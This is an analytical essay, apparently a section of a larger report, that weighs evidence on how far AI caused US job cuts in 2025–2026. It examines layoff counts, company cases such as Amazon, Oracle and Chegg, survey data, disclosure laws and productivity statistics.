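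It can be hard to tell whether a company is cutting jobs because AI already does the work, because it expects AI to do it, or to pay for AI. Jack Dorsey, co-founder of the payments company Block, said that "a significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more", but those tools only partly exist. Atlassian, a software company, said more plainly in March 2026 that its cuts would "self-fund further investment in AI".

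All four kinds of cut can meet the definition, but software has replaced the workers only in the first, which is probably what most people picture when they read that AI eliminated 55,000 jobs.

Peter Cappelli, the Wharton professor, says companies that cite AI often mean only that they expect it to do the work. He told Lichtenberg that their announcements tend to say "We expect that AI will cover this work", and added, "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping." This is a good reason not to treat the AI count as a measure of what software can do, but a weaker reason to think the stated reason is false, because managers can cut jobs in the hope that AI will replace them. If the software disappoints them, they may have to rehire, but AI, or their belief in it, was still why people lost their jobs.

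### Amazon's changing explanations

Amazon affects the 2025 figure most, since its 14,000 job cuts in October apparently make up at least a quarter of the job cuts attributed to AI. Its management has given several explanations for its shrinking office workforce.

Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* quotes a June 2025 memo to staff in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, forecast that the company would "reduce our total corporate workforce as we get efficiency gains" from AI. When Amazon announced the 14,000 job cuts in October, it told employees that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that the company needed to be leaner. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and blamed culture, by which he meant too many layers of management.

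Amazon kept to that explanation. In November, Jassy was stressing efficiency and less bureaucracy, according to *Amazon Lays Off 660 NYC Workers Amid AI Shift* (710 WOR, 2025). *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company blamed bureaucracy again when it announced 16,000 more cuts in January.

These statements are less contradictory than they look. The memo was a forecast, and "not right now" doesn't rule out its coming true later. A company can also have too many managers and expect AI to reduce the number it needs. Jassy's denial deserves some weight because Amazon sells AI services and would benefit from presenting itself as proof that they work. But he also had a reason to deny AI's role, because he had to reassure employees who had read the memo.

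AI most likely made Amazon's cuts somewhat larger but wasn't the main reason for them. If so, attributing either all or none of the 14,000 cuts to AI would misstate its role. Amazon may also have cut jobs to free up money for its heavy spending on AI, but it hasn't given that as a reason, and outsiders can't tell how much it mattered.

### Oracle's 2026 cuts

Oracle, the database and cloud-computing company, has been more willing to blame AI. According to Tech.co, it let go of about 21,000 employees worldwide in a year and wrote in its annual report that its uses of AI across its operations "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". An annual report is better evidence than a press interview because a company can face legal action for misleading investors in it. But Oracle doesn't specify in that sentence how many of the 21,000 job cuts resulted from AI.

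The Irish Times instead attributes the same 21,000 cuts to increased investment in AI. A former Oracle strategist told the paper that managers had pressed staff to use AI and that "they were using us to train something" that would replace them. She is in a legal dispute with the company, and her account covers only one role, but it suggests that Oracle, besides needing money, had some hope of automating the work.

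Under either explanation, AI meets the definition of a cause, because without the AI boom Oracle would have had neither the tools nor the spending plans. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that AI caused many of these cuts, but only weak evidence that it now does the work of 21,000 people.

Researchers can also exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) lists cuts of approximately 30,000 at Oracle in the first quarter of 2026 alone, along with 16,000 at Amazon, 11,000 at Dell, 4,000 at Block and more than 2,000 at Meta. It says that nearly all of these companies gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason. The cuts total about 63,000, more than twice the 27,645 that Challenger attributed to AI across all employers in the same quarter. Amazon, which made about a quarter of the listed cuts, had blamed bureaucracy.

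### Chegg's lost customers

Chegg's case is the clearest of the three, although it didn't replace the people it dismissed with software. Students who once paid Chegg for answers could get them from ChatGPT for free. The company blamed its October 2025 cuts on AI and on a fall in traffic from Google. AI was also partly behind the fall in traffic, since Google had begun to show AI-written answers above its search results.

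Chegg might have shrunk even without chatbots, because demand for online study help was unusually high during the pandemic, but it is unlikely to have cut nearly half its staff. AI therefore caused most of these cuts, and that would be true even if Chegg had never used AI itself.

Citing AI pleases investors only if the company appears to be benefiting from it. In May 2023, Chegg's shares lost almost half their value in a day after its chief executive said ChatGPT was hurting customer growth.

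### The case for AI washing

AI washing means naming AI as the reason for job cuts that an employer made mainly for other reasons. The case that it is common rests on three premises:

1. Investors react better to a story about technology than to an admission of weak demand or over-hiring.
2. Executives know this, or at least believe it.
3. Executives therefore name AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

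"We suspect some firms are trying to dress up layoffs" as good news, Oxford Economics wrote in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes. That cautious wording fits the evidence. Oxford Economics gave a motive, pleasing investors, which makes AI washing plausible, but it did not say how many companies had done it.

Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, gave Rogelberg a fuller account of the motive. She said companies had struggled with tariffs, falling immigration and other policy uncertainty, and had hired too many people after the pandemic. No chief executive, in her view, wants to tell shareholders, "Hi, I'm a really bad CEO", and it is much easier to say that the world is changing and the company is preparing for it. Her argument would also apply to an executive who sincerely believes that explanation.

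Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, also thinks companies announced many of these cuts to "impress" investors. He told The Irish Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that companies were automating much work. Like Cappelli's remark, this shows AI may not be doing the work yet, but it doesn't rule out the other ways AI can cause a cut.

### How investors react

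The first premise can be tested because share prices are public. The economists Henry Farber and Kevin Hallock studied thousands of job-cut announcements by large US companies between 1970 and 1999. Share prices tended to fall after the announcements, but the reaction became less negative over the three decades. One explanation they considered was that companies had at first cut jobs mostly because demand was weak, but increasingly did so to become more efficient. That would fit the premise, because it implies that investors care why a company is cutting jobs. But the study ends long before companies began citing generative AI.

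The most relevant recent evidence is a Financial Times analysis published by The Irish Times. Fewer than half of the job-cut announcements in the past year led to a share-price rise the next day, though shares in some companies, including Block and the network-equipment maker Cisco, rose significantly after they announced cuts. Companies that cited AI as a factor underperformed the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy share index, by almost 10% over the following 30 trading days.

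*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites another study with a similar result, in which share prices fell at 56% of companies in the months after they announced job cuts. That figure covers job cuts in general, so it is weak evidence about the effect of naming AI as the reason.

These results count against the idea that blaming layoffs on AI reliably lifts a company's share price. They don't refute the first premise, which concerns how investors would have reacted to a different explanation. Suppose two software companies have both lost 10% of their sales and both cut 500 jobs. One blames AI and its shares fall by 3%, while the other admits to weak demand and its shares fall by 8%. Blaming AI has helped the first company, even though its shares fell. A fair test would need many such pairs, and neither study provides them. Many of the companies in the Financial Times analysis were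 probably in trouble already, since investors had sold off software shares in 2026, fearing that AI would harm the industry.

The second premise requires only that executives believe investors like AI layoffs, and they may believe this even if share price movements don't support it. The third premise has the least evidence. In 2025 employers attributed 253,206 cuts to market and economic conditions, more than four times as many as to AI. If citing AI were an easy way to please investors, employers would probably have cited it for more of their cuts.

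Amazon's cuts also fit the AI-washing theory badly. Its chief executive denied on a call with investors that the company was replacing staff with AI, which would be an unlikely move if it wanted credit from them for doing so. If Amazon's cuts don't belong in the AI count, they were included mainly because of how Challenger's staff classified them rather than because of AI washing. Oxford Economics may therefore be right that the 2025 count is too high but wrong about the largest source of the error.

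### What would show that a cut was mislabelled

Suspecting that companies in general mislabel job cuts isn't enough to show that a particular company did. To show that Calder mislabelled its 1,000 cuts, an investigator would need evidence of what its managers would have done without AI.

The best evidence would be dated internal plans. If Calder's finance department had proposed the same 1,000 cuts before anyone discussed AI, then AI probably wasn't the cause. If the original plan had 700 cuts and managers added 300 after a successful trial of the software, then AI was the cause of those 300.

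Outsiders can sometimes also see what happens to the work after the job cuts, which helps show whether AI was the cause. Calder might advertise the same jobs again six months later, move them to a country with lower wages, or turn out to have no working software for the tasks. Any of these would cast doubt on a claim that AI already does the work, but wouldn't disprove a claim that managers expected it to, so the investigator has to establish which claim the company made.

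The kinds of jobs cut can also help show whether the stated reason is the real one. Meta cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2026 from its metaverse division, which builds virtual-reality products, while redirecting money to AI devices. It cut these jobs because it was scaling back a product, not because software could do the work. An announcement could accurately attribute the cuts to a change in investment, but not to efficiency gains from AI.

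Evidence that a company over-hired does not rule out AI as a cause of its job cuts. A company that doubled its staff during the pandemic may have too many people and also have found software that does some of their work. Comparing it with a competitor that hired just as fast but made little use of AI, if one exists, would give a rough estimate of how many jobs it would have cut because of over-hiring alone.

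### Reasons to keep quiet about AI

Employers also have reasons not to cite AI when they cut jobs. Andy Challenger has said that some want to avoid the press attention, and his firm has warned that naming AI can drive away employees and recruits. Remaining staff may also stop cooperating with new software if they think, as the former Oracle strategist did, that they are training their replacements.

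According to Fortune (2024), UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, told investors in early 2024 that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. She gave the example of salespeople who could now put together proposals without asking pricing experts. A spokesperson later told the press that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had made no explicit connection between AI and the layoffs. Executives seem to adjust the explanation to the audience, which supports both the second premise of the AI-washing argument and the case for concealment.

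Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of a company that sells software for managing layoffs, sees a "real reputational risk" in attributing layoffs to AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). She has a commercial interest in employers worrying about how they handle layoffs, but her clients are the people who decide whether to cite AI.

Employers also have a legal reason not to cite AI for job cuts. If an employer says publicly that AI has replaced its staff, dismissed workers and their lawyers can use the statement against it. The risk would grow if legislators made AI layoffs more expensive than others, as one New York bill would, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for deliberate violations.

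The national figure is more sensitive to the rate at which employers hide AI's role in job cuts than to the rate at which they falsely blame AI. If half of the 54,836 cuts attributed to AI in 2025 were really for other reasons, removing those 27,418 cuts would lower AI's share from 4.5% to 2.3%. But employers also announced 836,809 cuts that Challenger recorded under reasons other than AI or the DOGE categories. If AI was the real cause of one in 30 of those, the two errors would roughly cancel out and the share would still be about 4.5%.

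Nobody knows either rate. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, told The Irish Times that she doubts the big AI layoff announcements but thinks AI is enabling much of the decline in hiring. If she is right, companies may be exaggerating AI's role in the cuts they publicise, while AI also affects decisions they never announce.

### New York's automation question

One way to learn more is to ask employers somewhere investors aren't the main audience. New York State's Department of Labor has done this since March 2025 on its form for WARN notices, which employers must file before large layoffs. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then have to name the technology.

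So far no employer has ticked the box for AI. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 notices from 162 employers in almost a year, covering nearly 28,300 workers. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported in May that no notice had attributed layoffs to AI or automation. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) repeated in December that no notice had cited AI, but gave no newer count.

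If one in 20 employers had been willing to tick the box, the chance of all 162 leaving it blank would be tiny:

0.95¹⁶² = 0.0002, or about one in 4,000

Assuming these employers decided independently, the result rules out the idea that one in 20 would admit to automation on the form. If only one in 100 were willing, the chance of this result would be about one in five. The result doesn't contradict Challenger's 4.5%, which is a share of jobs. A few very large companies account for most of the AI count, so the share of employers naming AI could be far below 4.5%.

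Amazon evidently didn't cite AI in a notice for its New York City layoffs. It laid off 660 people there in the autumn of 2025, according to 710 WOR. A layoff of that size would normally require a notice, and no employer has cited AI in one. This is consistent with Jassy's denial but not with how Challenger apparently classified the company.

The zero is suspicious, though, because the question covers all automation, not just AI. Employers have been replacing staff with machines and ordinary software for decades, so it is hard to believe that automation contributed to none of the layoffs in 750 notices. Most likely, some employers had reason to tick the box but left it blank.

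The design makes that easy. The National Law Review points out that New York never changed the underlying law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or assume that it must be the sole cause even though the form says "contributed". Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' reluctance to admit AI's role as an obstacle when Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan in January 2025.

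### What employers tell the Federal Reserve

Surveys by the Federal Reserve's regional banks avoid part of this problem, because the banks publish totals and don't name the companies. Each August the New York Fed asks businesses in New York and northern New Jersey whether they use AI and whether they have laid anyone off because of it in the past six months. The survey leaves out businesses that use AI only to search for information. The first two columns below come from the New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), and the last column is their product.

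| August survey | Service firms using AI | AI users that laid off workers because of AI | Share of all service firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2025 | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 2026 | 61% | 4% | 2.4% |

No manufacturers reported such layoffs in any of the three years.

AI layoffs were therefore uncommon among these firms even when they had no reason to impress investors or fear bad press. The 2025 result is especially relevant to the one-in-twenty figure, although it covers only the months up to August, and most of that year's AI-attributed cuts came later. The fall from 10% to 1% and the rise to 4% look too erratic to be a trend, and may reflect small numbers of respondents more than any change in what firms did.

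The percentages are shares of firms. A company that dismissed one worker counts as much as one that dismissed 5,000, so the percentages can't be converted into a share of job cuts. The region also has few of the West Coast technology companies that dominate Challenger's AI count.

More firms said AI had affected their hiring than said it had led to layoffs. In 2026, about 15% of service firms using AI said they had hired fewer people because of AI, up from 12% the year before, while 13% said they had hired more. In a Dallas Fed survey cited in the New York Fed's 2025 article, 10% of business executives said AI had reduced their need for workers.

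In August 2025, 13% of AI-using service firms expected to lay people off because of AI within six months. About the same share had expected to in 2024, but a year later only 1% reported having done so. Employers' expectations, including announcements that AI will let them shrink, are therefore a weak guide to how many jobs they will cut.

### What finance chiefs expect

The Atlanta and Richmond Feds and Duke University regularly run a larger, national survey of chief financial officers, who usually know both the budget and the staffing plans. According to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), 603 panel members answered questions about AI between 11 November and 16 December 2025. The researchers collected another 145 responses by mid-January from members of a finance executives' association, companies with links to the Nasdaq exchange, and Duke graduates in finance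 and technology.

Fortune (2026) reports that 44% of the finance chiefs surveyed planned some AI-related job cuts. Scaled up to the whole economy, their answers implied a loss of about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or 0.4% of 125 million jobs. About half of the lost jobs would be white-collar.

The researchers used almost the same comparison as this section's definition. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI to trim administrative roles, CFOs say* describes the 0.4% as a reduction from what headcount would otherwise have been. On that basis, AI had essentially no effect on employment in 2025.

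This doesn't contradict Challenger's count for 2025. The 54,836 cuts attributed to AI equal only 0.04% of 125 million jobs, which would be barely detectable in such a survey. Companies that hired because of AI could also have offset those that cut. But the survey makes it unlikely that AI eliminated many more jobs in 2025 than employers disclosed, unless finance chiefs also hid this from the researchers or didn't know.

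Fortune describes the 502,000 as a ninefold increase on the 55,000 AI-attributed cuts of 2025, but the survey behind the 502,000 includes jobs that companies never fill, while Challenger's 55,000 includes only announced cuts. A fair comparison would use the survey's own figures, which are roughly zero for 2025 and an expected 0.4% for 2026. The 0.4% is a forecast, and the New York Fed's experience suggests treating it with caution. In another working paper that The Irish Times cites, executives in the US and Europe expected AI to reduce headcount by a similarly modest 0.7% over three years.

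### The discontinued federal statistics

Until 2013, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics ran a programme called Mass Layoff Statistics, which identified layoffs from unemployment benefit claims instead of company announcements. When at least 50 former employees of one workplace filed new claims within five weeks, state officials contacted the employer. If the layoffs lasted more than 30 days, the officials asked how many people had lost their jobs and why. Automation was one of the possible reasons.

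Unlike the Challenger tally, this design picked up layoffs that employers had never announced, and it published totals without naming companies, so employers had less reason to shape their answers for investors or the press. But it still depended on what employers said. An employer that laid people off after a fall in orders could give that as the reason even if new machinery had determined whose jobs were cut.

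Budget cuts ended the programme nine years before ChatGPT appeared, so it has no data on generative AI. If it had continued, researchers could have compared its automation category directly with Challenger's AI category in 2025.

### Laws and bills on disclosure

Several states and members of Congress want to make employers report AI's role in layoffs. New York already asked employers about this, and by early December 2026 there were also two new state laws, though California's had not yet taken effect.

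| Measure | What employers would report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York WARN question | Layoffs to which automation contributed | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change | In effect since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Layoffs that AI or other automation caused "in whole or in substantial part" | Signed 30 September 2026, takes effect July 2027 |
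| New York AI Labor Information Act | Jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI, including unfilled positions | Through the legislature, unsigned on 4 September 2026 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs largely due to AI | Before Congress |

California's law adds to the state's version of the WARN Act. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) explains that employers will have to describe the job functions that AI or other technology will automate, and that the state will publish a quarterly summary. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties.

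The law applies only when technology is "replacing or automating employment positions". That covers work AI already does and probably work that managers expect it to do. It doesn't seem to cover Atlassian's cuts to pay for AI investment, or Chegg's cuts after it lost customers. Legislators also dropped an earlier provision that would have required employers to report when they stopped hiring because of AI, so the law will miss the effect that more of the New York Fed's respondents reported.

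New York's AI Labor Information Act would go further. It would apply to publicly traded companies and to businesses with more than 50 employees in the state, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). They would report every year on workers displaced by AI, positions they chose not to refill and jobs that AI created. The state would publish the results by industry, region and business size, so individual companies should have less reason to worry about bad publicity. The bill was still awaiting Hochul's signature in early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026), and Giella's December article on state laws doesn't mention it.

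New York legislators have also proposed the Automation Displacement Protection Act, which carries the $10,000 penalties. It would entitle affected workers to 90 days of continued employment or pay, or a place in a retraining programme. That might help the workers, but it would make the data less accurate, because employers would save money by deciding that AI was not a substantial cause.

In the U.S. Senate, Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) on 5 November 2025, and it went to committee. *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026), from Congressman Steven Horsford's office, announced a House version on 19 June 2026. When the senators presented their draft, CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives, reported that it would give public companies and federal agencies 30 days after each quarter to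 disclose how many people they had laid off largely because of AI.

The wording of these measures would affect the totals as much as employers' honesty would. Calder cut 1,000 jobs and would have cut 700 without AI. AI contributed to the layoffs, so Calder should tick New York's box. Its lawyers could argue either way about whether 30% is a "substantial part" under California's law. Under the federal bill, Calder could reasonably report either zero, because the layoffs as a whole were not largely due to AI, or 300, if it could identify the people the software replaced.

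## Whether the figure supports Oxford Economics' conclusion

Oxford Economics was probably right that companies were not replacing workers with AI on a significant scale in 2025, but the AI share is weak support for that conclusion. The firm's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Employers cite AI for few of the job cuts they announce.
2. Those cuts are few compared with the number of people who lose their jobs every month.
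3. Some employers cite AI for cuts they made for other reasons.
4. If AI were replacing workers at scale, productivity growth should be speeding up, and generally it isn't.
5. Companies are therefore not replacing workers with AI on a significant scale.

The brief also answers an objection, that rising unemployment among graduates shows AI taking over entry-level work.

The claim that employers rarely cite AI restates the AI share. The comparison with monthly job losses divides the same AI count by a larger total, so any mistake in Challenger's count affects both. The point about exaggeration matters only because it suggests which way the count is wrong. The arguments about productivity and graduates don't depend on the AI share.

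How well this evidence supports the conclusion depends on what "significant" means. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all junior office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20%. There is strong evidence that nothing like this was under way in 2025, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that AI put a few hundred thousand people out of work.

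### If employers' reasons are unreliable

Oxford Economics claims that employers exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, but if their explanations are unreliable when they blame AI, they may be equally unreliable when they blame the economy. A low AI share is then good evidence for Oxford Economics' conclusion only if employers overstate AI's role more often than they hide it. The firm thought they did, because investors prefer a story about technology, but employers also have reasons to hide AI's role, and nobody has measured either error well.

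Concealment could also distort the share more, since it could affect any of the 836,809 cuts that Challenger listed under reasons other than AI and DOGE.

It would still take a lot of concealment to make AI a leading cause of the announced cuts. Suppose AI was really behind 20% of them, and that all the AI-attributed cuts were genuine:

Cuts caused by AI: 20% × 1,206,374 = 241,275

Hidden cuts: 241,275 − 54,836 = 186,439

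Share of other cuts with a hidden AI cause: 186,439 ÷ 836,809 = 22%

AI's share of the cuts would still be low even if employers had hidden its role in one in five of the cuts they attributed to other causes. It is hard to believe they hid more than that, because finance chiefs reported in a confidential survey that AI had essentially no effect on employment in 2025. The bigger gap in the figure is that it leaves out layoffs employers never announce, which make up more than nine-tenths of the total.

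The comparison with monthly job losses has a different weakness. Those losses are so large that even a major effect from AI could look small beside them. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that AI could displace about 15 million US workers over a decade. Spread evenly, that would be 125,000 a month, or 7% to 8% of the 1.5 million to 1.8 million monthly job losses given in the brief. Few people would call the loss of 15 million jobs insignificant, yet each month's share of it would be a small part of normal turnover.

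### The productivity test

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers who each work 40 hours a week. AI replaces five of them, and the insurer settles as many claims as before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers | 100 | 95 |
| Hours worked per week | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| Claims settled per week | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Claims settled per hour | 2.00 | 2.11 |

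Output per hour rises by 5.3%. If every employer made this gain in the same year, national productivity growth would rise from about 2% to more than 7%. The same gain spread over five years would add about one percentage point a year.

The test works even if the five people find new jobs. If those jobs are as productive as their old ones, the economy gets 5% more output from the original 4,000 hours. If they are only half as productive, it gets 2.5% more.

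This makes productivity a good test for mass replacement but a poor one for anything smaller. In an economy with 125 million jobs, AI would have to replace about 1.25 million people in a year to add one point to productivity growth. The 54,836 AI-attributed cuts of 2025 would have added only 0.04 points, even if software had taken over every one of those jobs. If AI had caused the same share of all layoffs as of announced cuts, the 911,000 people affected would have added about 0.7 points. Productivity growth often changes by that much from one year to the next:

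| Period | Growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2022 | −1.5% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 2.8% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

These figures cover nonfarm businesses. The growth rates for 2022 to 2024 come from the January edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the 2025 rate from the August edition, and the latest rate from the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

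### Whether productivity was accelerating

When Oxford Economics issued its brief, the latest official figures showed productivity had grown 1.5% over the year to the second quarter of 2025, well below the 2024 rate. The next day the bureau reported growth at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter and raised its second-quarter rate from 3.3% to 4.1%. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the jump to heavy business investment in AI.

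That does not by itself refute the brief. An annual rate shows what would happen if one quarter's growth continued for a year, and single quarters are erratic. Productivity had fallen at the start of 2025, so part of the jump was a rebound, and growth over the four quarters was only 1.9%.

Productivity growth since the beginning of 2023 is better evidence of acceleration. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculates that it averaged 2.7% a year, well above its trend. But productivity had fallen the year before, and starting from that low point raises the average. The faster growth also began when employers were attributing hardly any job cuts to AI.

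The most recent figures have not settled the matter. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, with output up 3.7% and hours up only 0.1%, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The four-quarter rate of 2.1% matches the average since 1947. Since late 2019 productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Growth has been faster than in the 2010s but has not sped up since large numbers of companies began citing AI for job cuts.

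Shortly before that release, Matthew Martin, a senior US economist at Oxford Economics, said the data pointed to "stronger productivity". In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), he explained that output was rising while weak hiring and a slow-growing labour force held down hours worked. Hours can therefore stagnate for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What the test can miss

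The brief acknowledged that new technology often takes years to raise productivity. Lichtenberg cites the economist Robert Solow's remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* describes AI adoption as still limited, though rising among large firms.

This objection is weaker when the question is whether AI has replaced people. If software takes over a job and output holds steady, output per hour rises at once. A delay is more likely when a company dismisses people before the software works, or hires others to install it. Slow productivity growth is therefore better evidence that AI wasn't doing many people's work than that it hadn't led employers to cut jobs.

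The business cycle is a more serious difficulty. When orders fall, employers often keep more staff than they need for a while, which lowers output per hour. Oxford Economics thought the recent slowdown in productivity growth fitted this pattern. But if weak demand was lowering productivity, it could also have hidden a gain from AI. If weak demand took one percentage point off productivity growth and AI added half a point, growth would still slow by half a point.

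The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that productivity reflects many influences besides technology, including investment, management and how fully businesses use their capacity. The bureau's main productivity measure excludes government and non-profit organisations, so it would not capture AI replacing staff at a federal agency or a charity.

Revisions can also be large. In January 2026 the bureau estimated that productivity across all businesses, including farms, had grown by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. By August it had raised that to 2.6%, mainly because it had cut its estimate of growth in hours from 0.6% to 0.1%. Replacing 625,000 workers would raise productivity by roughly the same half a point.

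Finally, the gains might be confined to a few industries. If AI replaced 5% of staff in industries that account for a tenth of all hours, national productivity would rise by only about 0.5%. Economists might miss a rise that small in the national figure, even though people in those industries would notice the change.

None of these objections makes mass replacement likely. The other influences would have had to lower productivity by about five points to hide the loss of 5% of all jobs in a single year. But they could easily hide the loss of a few hundred thousand jobs.

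### Graduate unemployment

US graduate unemployment rose to a peak of 5.5% in March 2025, and some commentators blamed the rise on companies giving graduates' work to AI. Oxford Economics thought the rise was probably "cyclical rather than structural", meaning that it came from a weak jobs market that could recover, rather than a lasting change in the work that employers need people to do.

The firm's evidence was that graduate unemployment had risen most in the economies with the softest labour markets. This is a reasonable argument, since companies in many countries can buy the same AI tools, and a general shortage of jobs would explain why graduates fared worse in some countries than in others. It would be stronger if it compared how much companies in each country used AI.

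Oxford Economics also pointed to a glut of graduates. More graduates can raise unemployment even if employers cut no jobs. With 1,000 graduates and 950 suitable jobs, 5% are unemployed. If the number of graduates grows by 20 and the number of jobs stays the same, the rate rises to 6.9%.

The growing supply of graduates explains the US figures less well. The share of 22- to 27-year-olds with a university education had risen to 35% by 2019, three years before ChatGPT and six years before the peak in graduate unemployment. An increase that had already happened by 2019 can't explain much of the later rise in unemployment unless the supply kept growing quickly. Oxford Economics gave graduate supply more weight in the Eurozone than elsewhere.

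The best reply to the brief is that a weak economy and AI can reduce hiring together. An employer that has to save money chooses which posts to leave empty, and AI may be the reason it chooses junior office jobs. The payroll study of young workers supports this, because a general slump doesn't easily explain why employment fell behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. Differences in education may account for part of the gap, though.

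Oxford Economics was therefore right not to treat the rise in graduate unemployment as proof that AI was replacing people, but it didn't show that AI had no part in that rise. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) describes a later report that was similarly limited, finding only that AI was not the primary or sole cause of graduate unemployment.

### Oxford Economics' March brief

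Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026), published on 19 March, covers the longer term rather than current layoffs and calls mass unemployment caused by AI improbable. For that to happen, AI would have to produce huge productivity gains and mainly replace workers rather than help them. The firm expected new kinds of jobs to appear, as they had after earlier technological advances. It also expected governments and central banks to respond to high unemployment and low inflation by cutting interest rates, lowering taxes or spending more.

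Most of this argument depends on history and on how policymakers would behave, not on AI's share of job cuts. The firm conceded that AI might be better at automating jobs than previous technologies. If it is, history is a less reliable guide.

The March brief also said there was plenty of evidence that AI was raising productivity by helping people do their jobs better. That is compatible with the January brief, because gains for some workers may be too small to show up nationally. But it means that although a lack of acceleration in productivity growth counts against mass replacement, faster growth would not prove it, since AI might just be helping employees work faster.

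### How the conclusion fared in 2026

The part of the firm's argument that relied on the AI share soon no longer held. The share rose to 20.6% in the first eleven months of 2026, and AI was the most common stated reason for cuts from March to July. In January the firm had said that employers cited traditional causes far more often than AI. During the first eleven months of 2025, employers blamed market and economic conditions for 4.5 times as many cuts as AI. Through October 2026, the totals were almost equal, at 130,531 for market and economic conditions and 121,401 for AI.

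Other measures gave little sign that AI was replacing workers at scale, which is what the share alone would have suggested. Total announced cuts fell by 41%, and Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.1% for October. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1% of their employees. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record.

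Oxford Economics' conclusion thus held up even though the AI share more than quadrupled, which suggests that the low share in 2025 was never strong evidence for it. But the low unemployment rate doesn't rule out harm to particular groups. It doesn't show whether people took worse jobs than they wanted, and it excludes those who stopped looking for work.

Other economists also saw little effect from AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, as seeing no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Anthropic sells AI and would benefit if the public were calm about jobs, although its chief executive made one of the most alarming predictions. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a Yale Budget Lab analysis of 14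 October found no clear link between AI use and employment.

### Goldman Sachs's analyses

Economists at Goldman Sachs agree that AI has not caused a wave of layoffs, but they see its effects in some industries and expect more. On 22 October 2026, Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimated that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs during the transition to AI, and that slower hiring could lower employment by another 3%. The estimate assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%.

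More importantly, Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady when the economy was growing and dropped sharply in recessions. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Companies seem to put off automation layoffs until business is bad.

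If AI follows the same pattern, low unemployment in 2026 is poor evidence about what will happen in the next recession. The pattern would also undermine the sharp distinction Oxford Economics draws between cyclical and structural unemployment among graduates, because a downturn could cause layoffs and AI could then keep those jobs from coming back. The evidence comes from older technologies, though, and AI may spread differently.

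In their outlook for 2027, published on 15 November, Goldman's economists expected another year of low hiring and few layoffs "before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact". They did not forecast a recession, so by Briggs's reasoning the main trigger for such layoffs would be missing in 2027.

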